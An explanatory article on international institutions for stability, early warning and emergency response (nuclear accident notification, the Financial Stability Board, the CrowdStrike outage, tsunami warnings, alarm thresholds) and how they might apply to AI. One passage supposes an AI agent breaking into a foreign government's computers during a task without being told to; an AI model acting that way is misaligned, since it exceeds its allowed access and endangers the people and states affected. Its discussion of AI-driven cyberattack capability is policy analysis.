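# Institutions for stability, early warning and emergency response, and their application to AI

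## What these institutions are for

Institutions for stability, early warning and emergency response are the organisations, treaties and standing arrangements through which governments prepare for and respond to dangers that cross borders. The people who run them look for weaknesses in systems that many countries share, warn others when something goes wrong, announce emergencies, organise help, and try to keep one state from mistaking another's accident for an attack. Finance, public health, nuclear power and military relations each have some institutions of this kind, but artificial intelligence (AI) has very few so far.

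A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and other countries found out from their own instruments. According to *Chernobyl* (1986), by the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection, the institute's staff heard at about ten in the morning on 28 April that gate monitors at Forsmark, a nuclear power plant on the Swedish coast, had sounded the alarm as employees were leaving. Forsmark itself seemed the likely source. The plant's managers found nothing abnormal in the reactor buildings or at the stacks, but they still evacuated everyone not needed to keep the plant running. Then a research centre 200 kilometres down the coast also reported raised radiation levels, and colleagues in Finland and Denmark confirmed the same, so the source had to be elsewhere.

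Sweden's defence research institute ran a network of very sensitive air samplers to check compliance with nuclear test bans. Its analysts heard of the problem at 12.15, took the newest filter from the Stockholm station, and saw from the proportions of different radioactive substances that a reactor had failed. Calculations suggested that the air had come from Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. By about one o'clock the analysts had a list of five Soviet sites, including Chernobyl, but Jensen and Lindhe write in *Monitoring the fallout* that suspicion first fell on Ignalina in Lithuania, which is much closer to Sweden.

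The Soviet government acknowledged the accident later that day, in a few sentences from its news agency, Tass. Christensen (1986), in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*, reported that the statement came only after Sweden, Finland, Norway and Denmark had announced abnormal readings. The White House spokesman said the United States had apparently received no notice through diplomatic channels.

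Getting from the first alarm to a short list in three hours was impressive, but a telephone call from Moscow would have made the work unnecessary. Filters in Stockholm also could not show most of what a neighbouring country would want to know, such as whether the reactor was still burning or what its operators meant to do next. The alarm came a day after some of Sweden's permanent radiation monitors had begun to register a rise, on 27 April. Even so, the knowledge was useful. Farmers kept dairy cows indoors where the fallout exceeded the limits, and the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection found that radioactive iodine in dairy milk stayed well below the permitted level even in heavily contaminated districts.

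Two treaties followed unusually fast. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that promotes nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons, had already published guidelines on reporting accidents in 1984. Its Board of Governors decided on 21 May to have two agreements drafted. Experts from 62 member states drafted them between 21 July and 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency adopted both texts on 26 September, five months to the day after the explosion, and 50 states signed at once, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* obliges a state to report an accident that may send dangerous radioactivity into another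 country. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* sets out how states ask for help and offer it.

Chatham House (2026), a London research institute, argues that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight and more often follow failure, and that rule-making after a crisis works best where institutions, expertise and monitoring equipment already exist. The rule-making that followed the Chernobyl nuclear accident is an example of both.

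Four older arrangements bear most closely on AI. Under the first, nuclear accident reporting, a state reports an accident to the IAEA, which passes the report on to the countries at risk. The Financial Stability Board, set up in response to the 2007–08 financial crisis, brings together central bankers, finance ministries and supervisors to look for weaknesses in the world's financial system. The World Health Organization (WHO) can formally alert all its member states by declaring a "public health emergency of international concern". Military hotlines let governments or commanders contact each other directly to ask about a worrying event, or explain one, before either side acts on a guess.

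### The fifth of seven models

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new international AI bodies and sorts them by function into seven models. The fifth model, "stabilization and emergency response", covers bodies meant to keep an emerging technology, or an emergency, from damaging social stability and international peace. The other six are for establishing what scientists agree on, helping states reach political agreement and set norms, coordinating national policies, enforcing standards or restrictions, running joint research, and sharing the benefits of the technology.

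These institutions have three groups of functions. The first is general stability management, which means assessing and reducing weak points in shared systems before an accident exposes them. The second is handling emergencies through early warning, a coordinated response, and "common knowledge" of the emergency, meaning that everyone knows there is one, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. The third is stabilising states' behaviour and expectations around AI, so that governments can trust what they see of one another's activities and avoid a military conflict that neither side wants.

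These institutions do very different work. A bank supervisor and a hotline officer have little in common from day to day, and it is far from obvious that one organisation could employ both. They belong to the same model mostly because they all respond when something goes wrong or prepare for when it does.

Few people had worked on institutions of this kind for AI. Maas and Villalobos describe just two proposals, against more than a dozen for enforcement, and remark that with so few proposals there were not yet many critiques. Their own critique is that once a dangerous AI system is in use, international institutions may find it very hard to agree on countermeasures and carry them out, or may do so far too slowly to matter. This objection is strong for a system that could copy itself across the world in minutes, but weaker for harms that unfold over days, as the Swedish milk example shows.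 Speed also depends partly on preparation. Chatham House expects that complete improvisation would take too long in an AI crisis, so it wants institutions to keep ready-made tools for particular situations, such as a protocol for reporting threats from AI-assisted weapons design. No AI emergency has yet tested whether such tools would be fast enough.

The gap remained after their review. When the Future of Life Institute later sorted existing international initiatives by topic in *Global Governance of AI*, it found none to list under emergency response.

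### Four terms and three test cases

An *incident* is an event in which a system causes or nearly causes harm. An *emergency* is an actual or imminent incident that needs faster or wider action than normal procedures allow. A *systemic vulnerability* is a feature of a connected system that lets one failure spread or affect many parts at once. A *notification* is a report of an incident from the party that knows about it to an authority or to others at risk.

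At Chernobyl the explosion was the incident, and it became an emergency almost at once, but notification did not come. There may also have been a systemic vulnerability. American industry experts told Christensen that the Soviet Union had 28 reactors of the same general type, so a flaw in the design could have threatened all of them. None of the four definitions depends on whether anyone meant harm. The definition of an emergency does depend on what the normal procedures are, so the same event can be an emergency in one country and routine in another that has prepared for it.

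A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions on its own, such as running programs, searching websites or sending messages, whereas a simple chatbot only replies to its user.

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take twice the safe dose of a medicine. If the patient falls ill, or a pharmacist catches the mistake just in time, that is an incident. It is not an emergency, because a doctor, a complaint and a correction by the company will deal with it, and no foreign government needs to know. But if hundreds of health services have built their chatbots on the same underlying model, the same mistake may appear in all of them at the same time, and the bad answer is then a sign of a systemic vulnerability. The patient's doctor cannot see this, but the developer might by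 comparing complaints from many customers, which is a reason to want notification even of harms that look small.

A faulty software update that stops hospitals in several countries is an emergency from the first hour. Surgeons cancel operations, ambulances have to go elsewhere, and no single hospital or ministry can fix the problem alone. The systemic vulnerability arose much earlier, when the hospitals came to depend on one product and let its supplier change it everywhere at once. Everyone else needs the supplier to tell them which version is at fault and how to remove it. The definitions of emergency and systemic vulnerability apply even if the case doesn't involve AI.

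An AI agent that enters a foreign government's computers while doing a task for its developer is harder to classify. Even if the agent only read a few files and arguably did no harm, the event counts as an incident, because the same access might have let it copy or delete them. Whether it is also an emergency depends less on what the agent did than on how the other government interprets it. Security staff there see a break-in from a company in a rival country, and they may not be able to tell from their logs whether anyone ordered it. If their government might retaliate within hours, the event is an emergency even though nothing has been damaged, because an exchange of diplomatic notes would be too slow.

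Notification is most awkward in this case. The developer is best placed to know that nobody told the agent to break in, but a company has no established channel to a foreign defence ministry. It would have to report to its own government, which would then have to pass the report to the foreign government, and the foreign government would have to believe it.

### Emergency functions and enforcement

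Licensing, inspection and enforcement begin earlier. A licensing authority decides who may build or release a system, inspectors check that licence holders keep to the conditions, and enforcement bodies act against those who do not. Maas and Villalobos treat this work as a separate model, meant to prevent the production, spread or irresponsible use of a dangerous technology. Its tools include bans, export controls, licences and verification.

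Chernobyl led to measures for preventing accidents and for responding to them. Under the notification convention, a state's duty begins when a release has happened or is likely. The convention doesn't set standards for reactors or forbid anyone to build one. At the same meeting in Vienna, the Los Angeles Times reported, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, said the agency would increase its voluntary inspections of plants' operating procedures from three a year to about 12 in 1987 and 20 a year by 1988. It would also consider mandatory minimum safety standards. More inspections might make another accident less likely, but they wouldn't help the people downwind if one happened.

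Calls for an "IAEA for AI" appear throughout the literature that Maas and Villalobos reviewed, and they focus mainly on the agency's Department of Safeguards, which monitors and verifies. Maas and Villalobos describe the 1986 notification procedure and the WHO's emergency declaration as promising examples that nobody had yet brought into the AI debate.

Inspection and early warning have different requirements, so it matters which one is used as a model for AI. An inspector needs the right to enter and some penalty to back it up. Someone who runs a warning system needs other people to report problems quickly. Those problems are often the reporters' own mistakes, so the prospect of a penalty gives them a reason to wait.

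The line between early warning and enforcement is not sharp. Defence researchers ran the Swedish air samplers to catch states that broke a nuclear test ban, which is verification and belongs with enforcement. On 28 April 1986, a filter from the same network helped to warn Sweden of a civilian accident. A government that can already measure what others are doing gets part of its early warning as a by-product, while one that cannot must rely on what others choose to tell it. With AI, governments may usually have to rely on what they are told, since a failure inside a company's own computers may leave nothing for outsiders to measure.

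Until recently, discussion of how these institutions might apply to AI relied on analogies. In 2026 AI agents caused real incidents, and in September the United States and China agreed on a channel for notifying each other of such incidents, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. But *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, by Lee and Hedlin, points out that frontier developers in the two countries do not currently supply the information the channel would need.

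## Finding and reducing systemic vulnerabilities

Stability management comes before incident reporting, while everything still appears to run well. A reporting channel is useful only once there is an incident to report.

People who do this work distinguish the *shock*, the event that starts the trouble, from the *vulnerability* that lets it spread. If a bank collapses because one of its traders hid his losses, the fraud is the shock. If fifty other banks had lent it money and cannot pay their own debts unless they are repaid, those loans are the vulnerability. A supervisor who tries to guess the next shock will usually be wrong, because it could be almost anything, but somebody could have counted the loans in the years before the collapse.

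Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why some systems turn small faults into disasters. His best-known example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which resulted from several faults that would not have caused much trouble alone. Pumps stopped, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the valve was sent the signal to close, and the operators believed that it had closed. Cooling water was escaping, but because of another reading they thought there was too much of it and cut back the emergency supply.

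Perrow named two conditions for accidents that no single fault explains. *Interactive complexity* means that the parts of a system affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see at the time. *Tight coupling* means that steps follow one another quickly and with little slack, so nobody can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a class can wait a week if the lecturer falls ill. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can predict fairly well what a breach will do. Perrow thought that where both conditions hold, such accidents were bound to happen eventually, however good the staff. Extra safety devices could make things worse by adding complexity.

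Other researchers found Perrow's theory too gloomy. A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found that crews had very few accidents because they trained and rehearsed constantly. Perrow also offered no way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes his theory hard to test. It is still a useful guide for a stability body, which should look for connections that nobody has mapped and ask for slack in the system.

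### Twenty hospitals

Suppose twenty hospitals each run their own records system, and each system has a 1% chance of failing in any year, independently of the others. The expected number of hospitals that lose their records is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 a year. If all twenty instead shared one system with the same 1% chance of failing, the expected number would still be 0.2, but any failure would affect all twenty hospitals at once.

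| | Twenty separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected hospital failures in a year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one hospital fails in a year | 18% | 1% |
| Chance that all twenty fail in a year | 10⁻⁴⁰ (practically nothing) | 1% |
| Chance of ten years with no failure at all | 13% | 90% |

If one of twenty hospitals fails, the other nineteen can take its ambulances. But if all twenty fail at once, the ambulances have nowhere to go, so the harm is much more than twenty times as great. An inspector who visits the hospitals one by one will find a 1% risk of failure at each, whether they would fail separately or together. Somebody has to compare the hospitals' suppliers to tell the two cases apart.

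Past experience is also misleading here. Over ten years, the separate systems will very probably fail once or twice and the shared system will probably not fail at all, so the shared system looks safer until it fails at every hospital at once.

Even a little sharing matters. If only a tenth of each hospital's risk comes from a common component, the chance that all twenty fail together is about 0.1% a year. But a single supplier may be more competent than twenty small computer departments. If the shared system had a failure rate of 0.2% a year, the expected number of hospital failures would drop by four-fifths. The region might then sensibly accept a one-in-500 chance each year of losing all twenty systems at once, provided the hospitals kept paper forms and practised using them.

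### How the Financial Stability Board works

Maas and Villalobos give the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national regulators, as their example of stability management. One proposal they found for AI, a Geotechnology Stability Board, would also coordinate national regulators. The G7 countries set up the FSB's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis, with members mostly from rich countries. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, turned it into the FSB, with more members and a broader mandate.

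The FSB (2026) brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international financial institutions, groups of regulators and committees of central bank experts. It reaches about 70 more jurisdictions through six regional groups. It has no power over any of them. The board states in its publications, such as *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), that its decisions create no legal rights or obligations. Members agree on a standard by consensus, and each then decides whether to put it into law.

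The work begins with surveillance, in which a standing committee collects members' views and data on possible weaknesses, judges which could cause trouble across borders, and compares them with whatever would absorb a shock, such as banks' capital. The framework that the board adopted for this in 2021 distinguishes shocks from vulnerabilities, as described above. The committee reports its findings to the full membership, which can order a closer study or ask another committee to design new rules. In April 2026, for example, the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, named government bond markets, asset prices and private credit as areas for closer monitoring. By then the board was about to publish a report on private credit and had begun further work on foreign exchange derivatives (FSB, 2026).

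Once standards are agreed, the FSB uses peer reviews to check how they are carried out. Experts from other member countries examine how one country has applied the standards, or how all members have handled one subject. The FSB publishes the results, and the only consequence for a country that does badly is some embarrassment. The FSB's newsletter *Stability Matters* (2025) announced reviews of Spain and the Netherlands, both on how well their financial sectors could withstand cyber incidents.

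The FSB also runs an early warning exercise with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in difficulty and monitors their economies. G20 leaders asked for it in November 2008. Twice a year, at the IMF's spring and annual meetings, staff of the two bodies brief ministers and central bank governors on unlikely events that would do great damage. The staff do not try to predict when these events will happen. The IMF concentrates on the economy and its links to finance, and the FSB on regulation and supervision. The session is closed and the findings normally stay secret. Ministers can therefore hear about a named country's weak banks without starting a run on them, but outsiders cannot check whether the warnings were any good.

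### Its record

The Financial Stability Forum did poorly before the crisis of 2007–08. In May 2007 it issued an update of its earlier work on hedge funds, but the worst losses came from mortgage securities that banks held, often through companies kept off their books. Its full diagnosis, with 67 recommendations, appeared in April 2008, eight months after the money markets seized up but still five months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The IMF did no better. Its own evaluation office concluded in 2011 that the Fund had given few clear warnings.

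The failure in March 2020 was different because the weakness was already known. As the coronavirus spread, investors around the world tried to turn their holdings into cash, and many withdrew money from funds that promise daily payouts but own assets that take longer to sell. Central banks had to buy bonds on an enormous scale to keep markets working. The FSB had identified this mismatch without foreseeing a pandemic and had published recommendations on it in January 2017, but many funds were still vulnerable to runs three years later. Banks held up well, in large part because governments had made them hold more capital after 2008.

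In March 2023, depositors took $42 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, and it failed the next morning. The bank was not on the FSB's yearly list of banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system, yet the US government considered the danger serious enough to protect every depositor. American supervisors had already seen many of the bank's problems, and according to the Federal Reserve's review, the bank had not yet dealt with 31 of their findings. Credit Suisse, which got into trouble days later, was on the FSB's list and had a plan for winding it down in an orderly way, but the Swiss government chose instead to arrange a takeover by UBS under emergency law.

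Critics say that weaknesses are identified but not fixed. A government that tightens its rules imposes costs on its own banks and funds, while every other country shares the benefit, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Defenders of the board reply that no government would let a committee in Basel write its banking law, that a treaty would have taken far longer, and that the capital rules agreed after 2008 took effect in most large economies without a treaty. They can add that nobody sees the crises that good preparation prevents. This is true, but it also makes the board's success hard to measure.

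The evidence suggests that voluntary rules work well while a disaster is fresh in people's minds, as with bank capital, but badly for weaknesses that have not yet caused harm. The FSB seems to accept part of the criticism. In October 2025 it announced that it would shift from making new policy to checking whether members had carried out the reforms they had agreed to, and would strengthen its surveillance (FSB, 2025).

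### AI as a source of financial instability

For AI, the shared records system might be a language model, the cloud service that runs it or the chips in the cloud company's data centres. The FSB divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models and applications. It found that the market for specialised chips is the most concentrated and that cloud computing is also significantly concentrated. The same companies are increasingly active in several layers, which makes it harder for a bank to change supplier in one layer without also changing supplier in others. Models that a bank can download and run on its own machines reduce this dependence on suppliers somewhat.

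The best figures on financial firms' reliance on outside AI suppliers come from British surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which the FSB cites. The three most used model suppliers made up 18% of those that firms named in 2022 and 44% in 2024. Over the same period, the share of firms' AI applications supplied by outside companies rose from 17% to a third. But the firms considered only about 16% of those applications highly important to their business, so a supplier's failure in 2024 would have caused most of them only minor problems.

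Institutions that depend on the most capable AI models can also lose access to them for political reasons. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors the stability of the financial system as a whole, reports that European institutions had only just gained some access to Anthropic's latest models when the company withdrew it, citing US export controls (*Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, 2026). In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, the Chatham House study of crises and rule-making, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) imagine a worse scenario in which the major AI providers fail simultaneously, bringing down banks, hospitals and food distribution together.

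Using several suppliers helps less if their models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors would match a third of the time on a question with three wrong answers. Twenty lenders with twenty different models may therefore still misjudge the same borrowers. The FSB worries that this could lead firms to make the same trades at the same time, but notes that there is little evidence so far that AI has moved markets in this way.

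Programs that share no error can also do damage by reacting to one another. On 6 May 2010, during a large automated sale of share futures, fast trading programs bought the contracts and sold them on to each other within seconds. US regulators found that in 14 seconds these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought a net total of only about 200. Prices plunged until the exchange's computers loosened the coupling, in Perrow's terms, by halting trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices then began to recover. AI agents that trade or negotiate for their owners could get into similar loops, possibly over hours and across several markets, where no single exchange can pause them. The FSB found that regulators have no direct measure of how AI models interact and have to rely on rough substitutes, such as the number of firms that use the same model.

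AI has also become a more traditional kind of vulnerability, because a sharp fall in AI companies' share prices could damage other markets even if every model worked perfectly. Investors have bid up these shares, often with borrowed money, and AI companies and cloud providers have invested in one another. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), a summary of Bailey's August 2026 letter to the G20, identifies these cross-investments as a route by which a fall in one market could spread to others.

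### Flaws found faster than anyone can fix them

In 2026 central bankers worried most about software. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model able to find unknown flaws in programs and carry out long attacks that exploit them, and released it only to selected partners. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on hacking exercises, and it solved 68.6% of those at expert level. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 71.4% within weeks. *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026), a paper from Banco de España, Spain's central bank, says it matters little whether Mythos is really better than its rivals, because several tools of this kind are likely to appear and spread in any case.

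In *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the data. Reports of critical software flaws rose from about ten a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026, and the Firefox browser's developers were soon fixing six times as many security bugs a month as before. Both increases may be good news, since reported flaws can be fixed. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that the increases also partly reflect a growing software industry with more people searching for flaws. They estimate that the computing for a full attack costs $5,000 to $10,000 per attempt with Mythos and $50 to $100 with the cheapest models, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

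Their most useful argument is that when a bank finds a flaw in a program used by a thousand banks, it pays the whole cost of the search but gets only a thousandth of the benefit. This incentive leads each bank to search too little, even if all of them are careful. The remedy is for banks to search together and share the results. Supervising each bank separately fails here for the same reason as in the hospital example.

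The ESRB is more worried about how little time defenders will have to fix flaws. Someone who finds a serious flaw customarily gives the supplier up to 90 days to fix it before telling the public, and in the past attackers often needed weeks more to build a working attack from a published flaw. According to the ESRB, the newest models can reportedly find a flaw and build an attack in less than a day. Releasing a fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the old program with the new one to find the flaw. A bank that takes a week to test a fix is exposed for that week. The ESRB expects attackers to have the advantage at first and defenders to have it in the long run, but it concedes that there is little data on what these models do outside tests.

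The IMF's view of AI's risks to finance changed a good deal between 2024 and 2026. Its *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2024* (2024) judged that existing rules already covered many of these risks, although unforeseen developments might still arise. In May 2026, its *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) warned that attackers could find and exploit weaknesses in many widely used systems at once, and that extreme losses could leave firms short of funds or insolvent. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF note from the end of June, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) expect familiar attacks to spread faster through shared technology, and see little danger from wholly new kinds of attack. They want firms to build their systems so that a break-in in one part cannot reach the rest.

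The FSB moved quickly for a body that works by consensus. In May, Reuters (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic would brief its members on Mythos at Bailey's request. After a meeting on 1 June, the board warned that rushed or badly executed corrections could make the problems worse, as MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026) reported. At the end of August, Bailey told G20 ministers that cyber risk was the most immediate concern about frontier AI. He asked governments to support the safe release of models, and financial firms to prepare for recovery, including by being able to rebuild critical systems on blank machines, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI most immediate concern to global finance*.

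Most of this is advice, and the request about releasing models is addressed to finance ministers, who in many countries have no authority over AI developers. The FSB added only that it was considering what it could do within its mandate and expertise.

The FSB's data on AI are also limited. For its 2025 study, it questioned member authorities and received 28 replies, from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half of the respondents collect data on AI every year, and none do so more often. They define AI differently, and firms disagree on whether a bought model they have modified counts as their own. Most of the surveys cover banks and insurers but not AI suppliers, who know far more about how many customers depend on them. Hardly any authority has looked closely at whether a firm could switch to another supplier. The board can use yearly figures of this quality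 to describe a slow trend, but it would have missed the whole period between Mythos's announcement in April and Bailey's warning in August.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a small update to its program for detecting intruders on Windows computers. A mistake in the update made the program read memory it should not have accessed. Because the program runs in the innermost part of the operating system, the whole computer crashed, and crashed again each time it restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The ESRB cites estimates that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion.

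The outage involved neither an attacker nor AI. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but recovery took days because many of the broken machines needed a technician to fix them in person. The event fits both of Perrow's conditions. Few people at an airline would have guessed that a security file could ground its planes, and the update reached customers everywhere before anyone could intervene.

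The FSB's letter to G20 ministers that month covered other issues, and its summary mentioned high debt, weaknesses outside the banking system, diverging interest rate policies and stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency (FSB, 2024). But the board had already addressed the general problem in December 2023, when it published a toolkit on financial firms' dependence on outside suppliers. In it, the board tells supervisors to consider how critical a service is, how concentrated its market is, how easily customers could replace it and how quickly they could recover.

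Nobody could have expected a stability body to find the faulty line of code in CrowdStrike's program. It would have needed to know four more ordinary facts: how many hospitals, airlines and banks relied on the program for work that could not stop; that a fault in it would bring down the whole computer; that repairs might have to be made by hand, one machine at a time; and that CrowdStrike sent this type of update to all its customers at once, including those who had chosen to receive new versions of the program late. A supervisor could have learned the first three from customers and engineers, but the last, which mattered most, was a detail of CrowdStrike's release practice, and someone would have had to ask the company about it.

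Financial supervisors often cannot question technology suppliers, because the suppliers are outside their remit, and the FSB has no remit over hospitals or airlines. The EU now requires most financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. The ESRB warns that the register may miss dependencies further down the supply chain, such as a free software component inside a supplier's product, and that some firms are exempt. Such a register would probably have shown that many banks used CrowdStrike, but not how CrowdStrike released its updates. How updates are released also matters when an AI developer changes a model overnight for hundreds of health services.

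The obvious remedy is to release every update in stages, which CrowdStrike began to do afterwards. Staging is riskier when the update fixes a security flaw, because customers who receive it later remain exposed while attackers study the fix. The ESRB describes a similar dilemma for financial firms, which can fix flaws quickly and risk an outage, or leave them open while testing the fix. But the stages can be short. The faulty file crashed computers almost as soon as it arrived, so trying it on 1% of machines for an hour would have limited the damage to about 85,000 machines, while delaying the update for the rest by an hour.

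## Early warning and when to sound it

Even a stability body that knows every supplier and shared component will miss some weaknesses. The people at risk then need an *early warning*, which is a message that danger is near or has begun, sent early enough for them to act.

A forecast is more general than a warning and describes what may happen at some point. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) recall in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that an influenza pandemic headed the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Nobody could have learned from the register when to close a school, and the preparations did not allow for a virus that spreads from people without symptoms. Detection only means that someone has noticed the danger. The gate monitors at Forsmark detected fallout from Chernobyl, but dairy farmers did not know to keep their cows indoors until somebody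 told them.

A working early warning system has four parts: someone to monitor the danger, a threshold for how much evidence is enough to sound the alarm, a way to get the warning to the people at risk, and a way for those people to act on it. UNDRR's *Early warning system*, a definition from the UN's disaster risk office, gives a slightly different list, which starts with knowledge of the risk and doesn't list the threshold separately. It adds that a failure in one part can make the whole system fail.

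### The Indian Ocean tsunami

On 26 December 2004 an earthquake of magnitude 9.1 off Sumatra caused a tsunami that killed 228,000 people in 14 countries, according to the University of Hawaiʻi (2025). Scientists knew of the earthquake almost at once. NOAA, the US agency for weather and the oceans, published a timeline of what staff did at its Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii, with some times still unconfirmed (NOAA, 2004).

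| Time after the alarm in Hawaii | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | Staff send a bulletin saying that Pacific coasts face no tsunami threat |
| About 8 minutes | Waves begin to hit northern Sumatra |
| 57 minutes | A second bulletin mentions a possible tsunami near the epicentre |
| About 1 hour 40 minutes | Waves reach Sri Lanka, India and Thailand |
| 4 hours 5 minutes | Reuters publishes its first story about casualties |
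| 4 hours 25 minutes | Staff tell scientists abroad, on the strength of the Reuters story, that there has been a destructive tsunami |

The staff had instruments to measure the earthquake but no buoys in the Indian Ocean to show whether a wave had formed. Their first estimate of the magnitude, about 8.0, was too low, and the first sea-level reading came from an Australian gauge more than four hours after the alarm. They had a clear procedure for deciding whether to warn Pacific countries, and they made the correct decision for those coasts.

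Sri Lanka and India still had more than an hour and a half, enough time for people to walk away from the beach. But neither country belonged to the Pacific system. The center's director said his staff had no contacts in their address book for that part of the world, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Across the Globe, a Warning Sounded*. Even a call to the right ministry might have achieved little, because the region had no system for passing a warning on to the coast, according to *26 December disaster*, an account by the UN's disaster reduction secretariat (UNISDR).

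Indonesia belonged to the Pacific system and received the bulletins, but the waves struck northern Sumatra about a minute after the first bulletin. NOAA points out that people so close to an earthquake have to know for themselves what the shaking means. On Simeulue, an island near the epicentre, families had handed down the story of a tsunami in 1907. With only the fourth part of the system working, the islanders ran uphill when the ground shook, and only seven of about 78,000 died.

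Accounts differ on how much the center's staff helped countries further away. The National Weather Service's *The Indian Ocean Tsunami of 2004* says they alerted East African countries well before the waves came, possibly saving thousands of lives. But in NOAA's timeline, the conference call with American embassies in Madagascar and Mauritius began about seven hours after the alarm, when the waves had passed Mauritius and were starting to reach the northern East African coast. Countries further south may still have had useful notice.

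People had asked for a tsunami warning programme outside the Pacific since 1985, with little result. After the 2004 tsunami, governments set up national warning centres around the Indian Ocean. According to NOAA, these centres belong to a regional system led by Australia, India and Indonesia.

### How sure is sure enough?

Whoever issues warnings rarely knows for certain that danger is coming. Let *p* be the probability that it is. Suppose that a justified warning saves *L*, after subtracting the cost of the precautions, and that a false one costs *C* in lost work and needless evacuation. A warning then brings an expected benefit of *pL* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worth giving when

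*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If a false warning does 1 unit of harm and a justified one prevents 99, it is worth warning once the probability of danger exceeds 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. A person who waits until danger is more likely than not will warn far too late.

Under the formula, the threshold also depends on whether people can act on a warning and on whose losses count. If the people at risk have nowhere to go, *L* is zero, the threshold rises to 100% and no warning is worth issuing. A company that bears all the losses from a false alarm but would get only a tenth of the benefit of a justified one will put *L* at 9.9 and stay silent until the probability passes 9%. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* cites this difference in stakes between those who issue warnings and those who receive them as a reason for an open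 rule that shows how probabilities and losses lead to a decision. By the paper's standard, many working systems, including the British Met Office's severe weather warnings, have no such rule.

Real emergencies are rare among the signals that come in, and this makes most warnings false even when the test is good. Suppose that 1 signal in 1,000 is a real emergency, and that a test catches 95% of the real ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Out of 100,000 signals the results would be:

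| | Real emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of 2,093 flagged signals, 95 are real, or about 4.5%. That is well above the 1% threshold, so it is right to warn even though about 21 of every 22 warnings will be false.

A more accurate alarm can even be worse. Suppose engineers halve the false-flag rate to 1%, but the test now catches only 80% of real emergencies. The old test saves 95 × 99 and wastes 1,998, a net gain of 7,407. The new one gains only 6,921, even though its flags are real more often, 7.4% of the time. It loses more by missing 15 extra emergencies than it saves by avoiding false alarms.

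Volcanologists have found the same pattern in real records. Mount Ontake in Japan erupted in 2014 with little warning and killed 63 people. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) applied a machine-learning forecast to the seismic data from 2013 and 2014. They estimated that acting on it would have avoided about 90% of the losses, with 40 false alarms. Each false alarm would have meant temporarily closing some hiking trails. The estimate covers a single eruption and assumes that hikers would still have obeyed the closure after dozens of needless ones.

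The same researchers calculated that the forecast at Whakaari in New Zealand cut total costs by 36% over about a decade, assuming that each false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five costs $20 million. But a warning system can cost more than it saves for years before an eruption justifies it, so anyone who reviews the budget during a quiet period will see only the false alarms.

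### What false alarms do to trust

A false alarm may also make people slower to respond to the next warning, which would make *C* larger than the calculation has assumed so far. Suppose the lost trust adds 4 to the original cost of 1. The threshold then rises to 5/(5 + 99), or 4.8%, and the signal that is real 4.5% of the time no longer justifies a warning. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a modelling study of flood warnings, notes that the thresholds weather services use make sense only if this "cry wolf" effect is taken into account, although researchers still dispute whether it exists.

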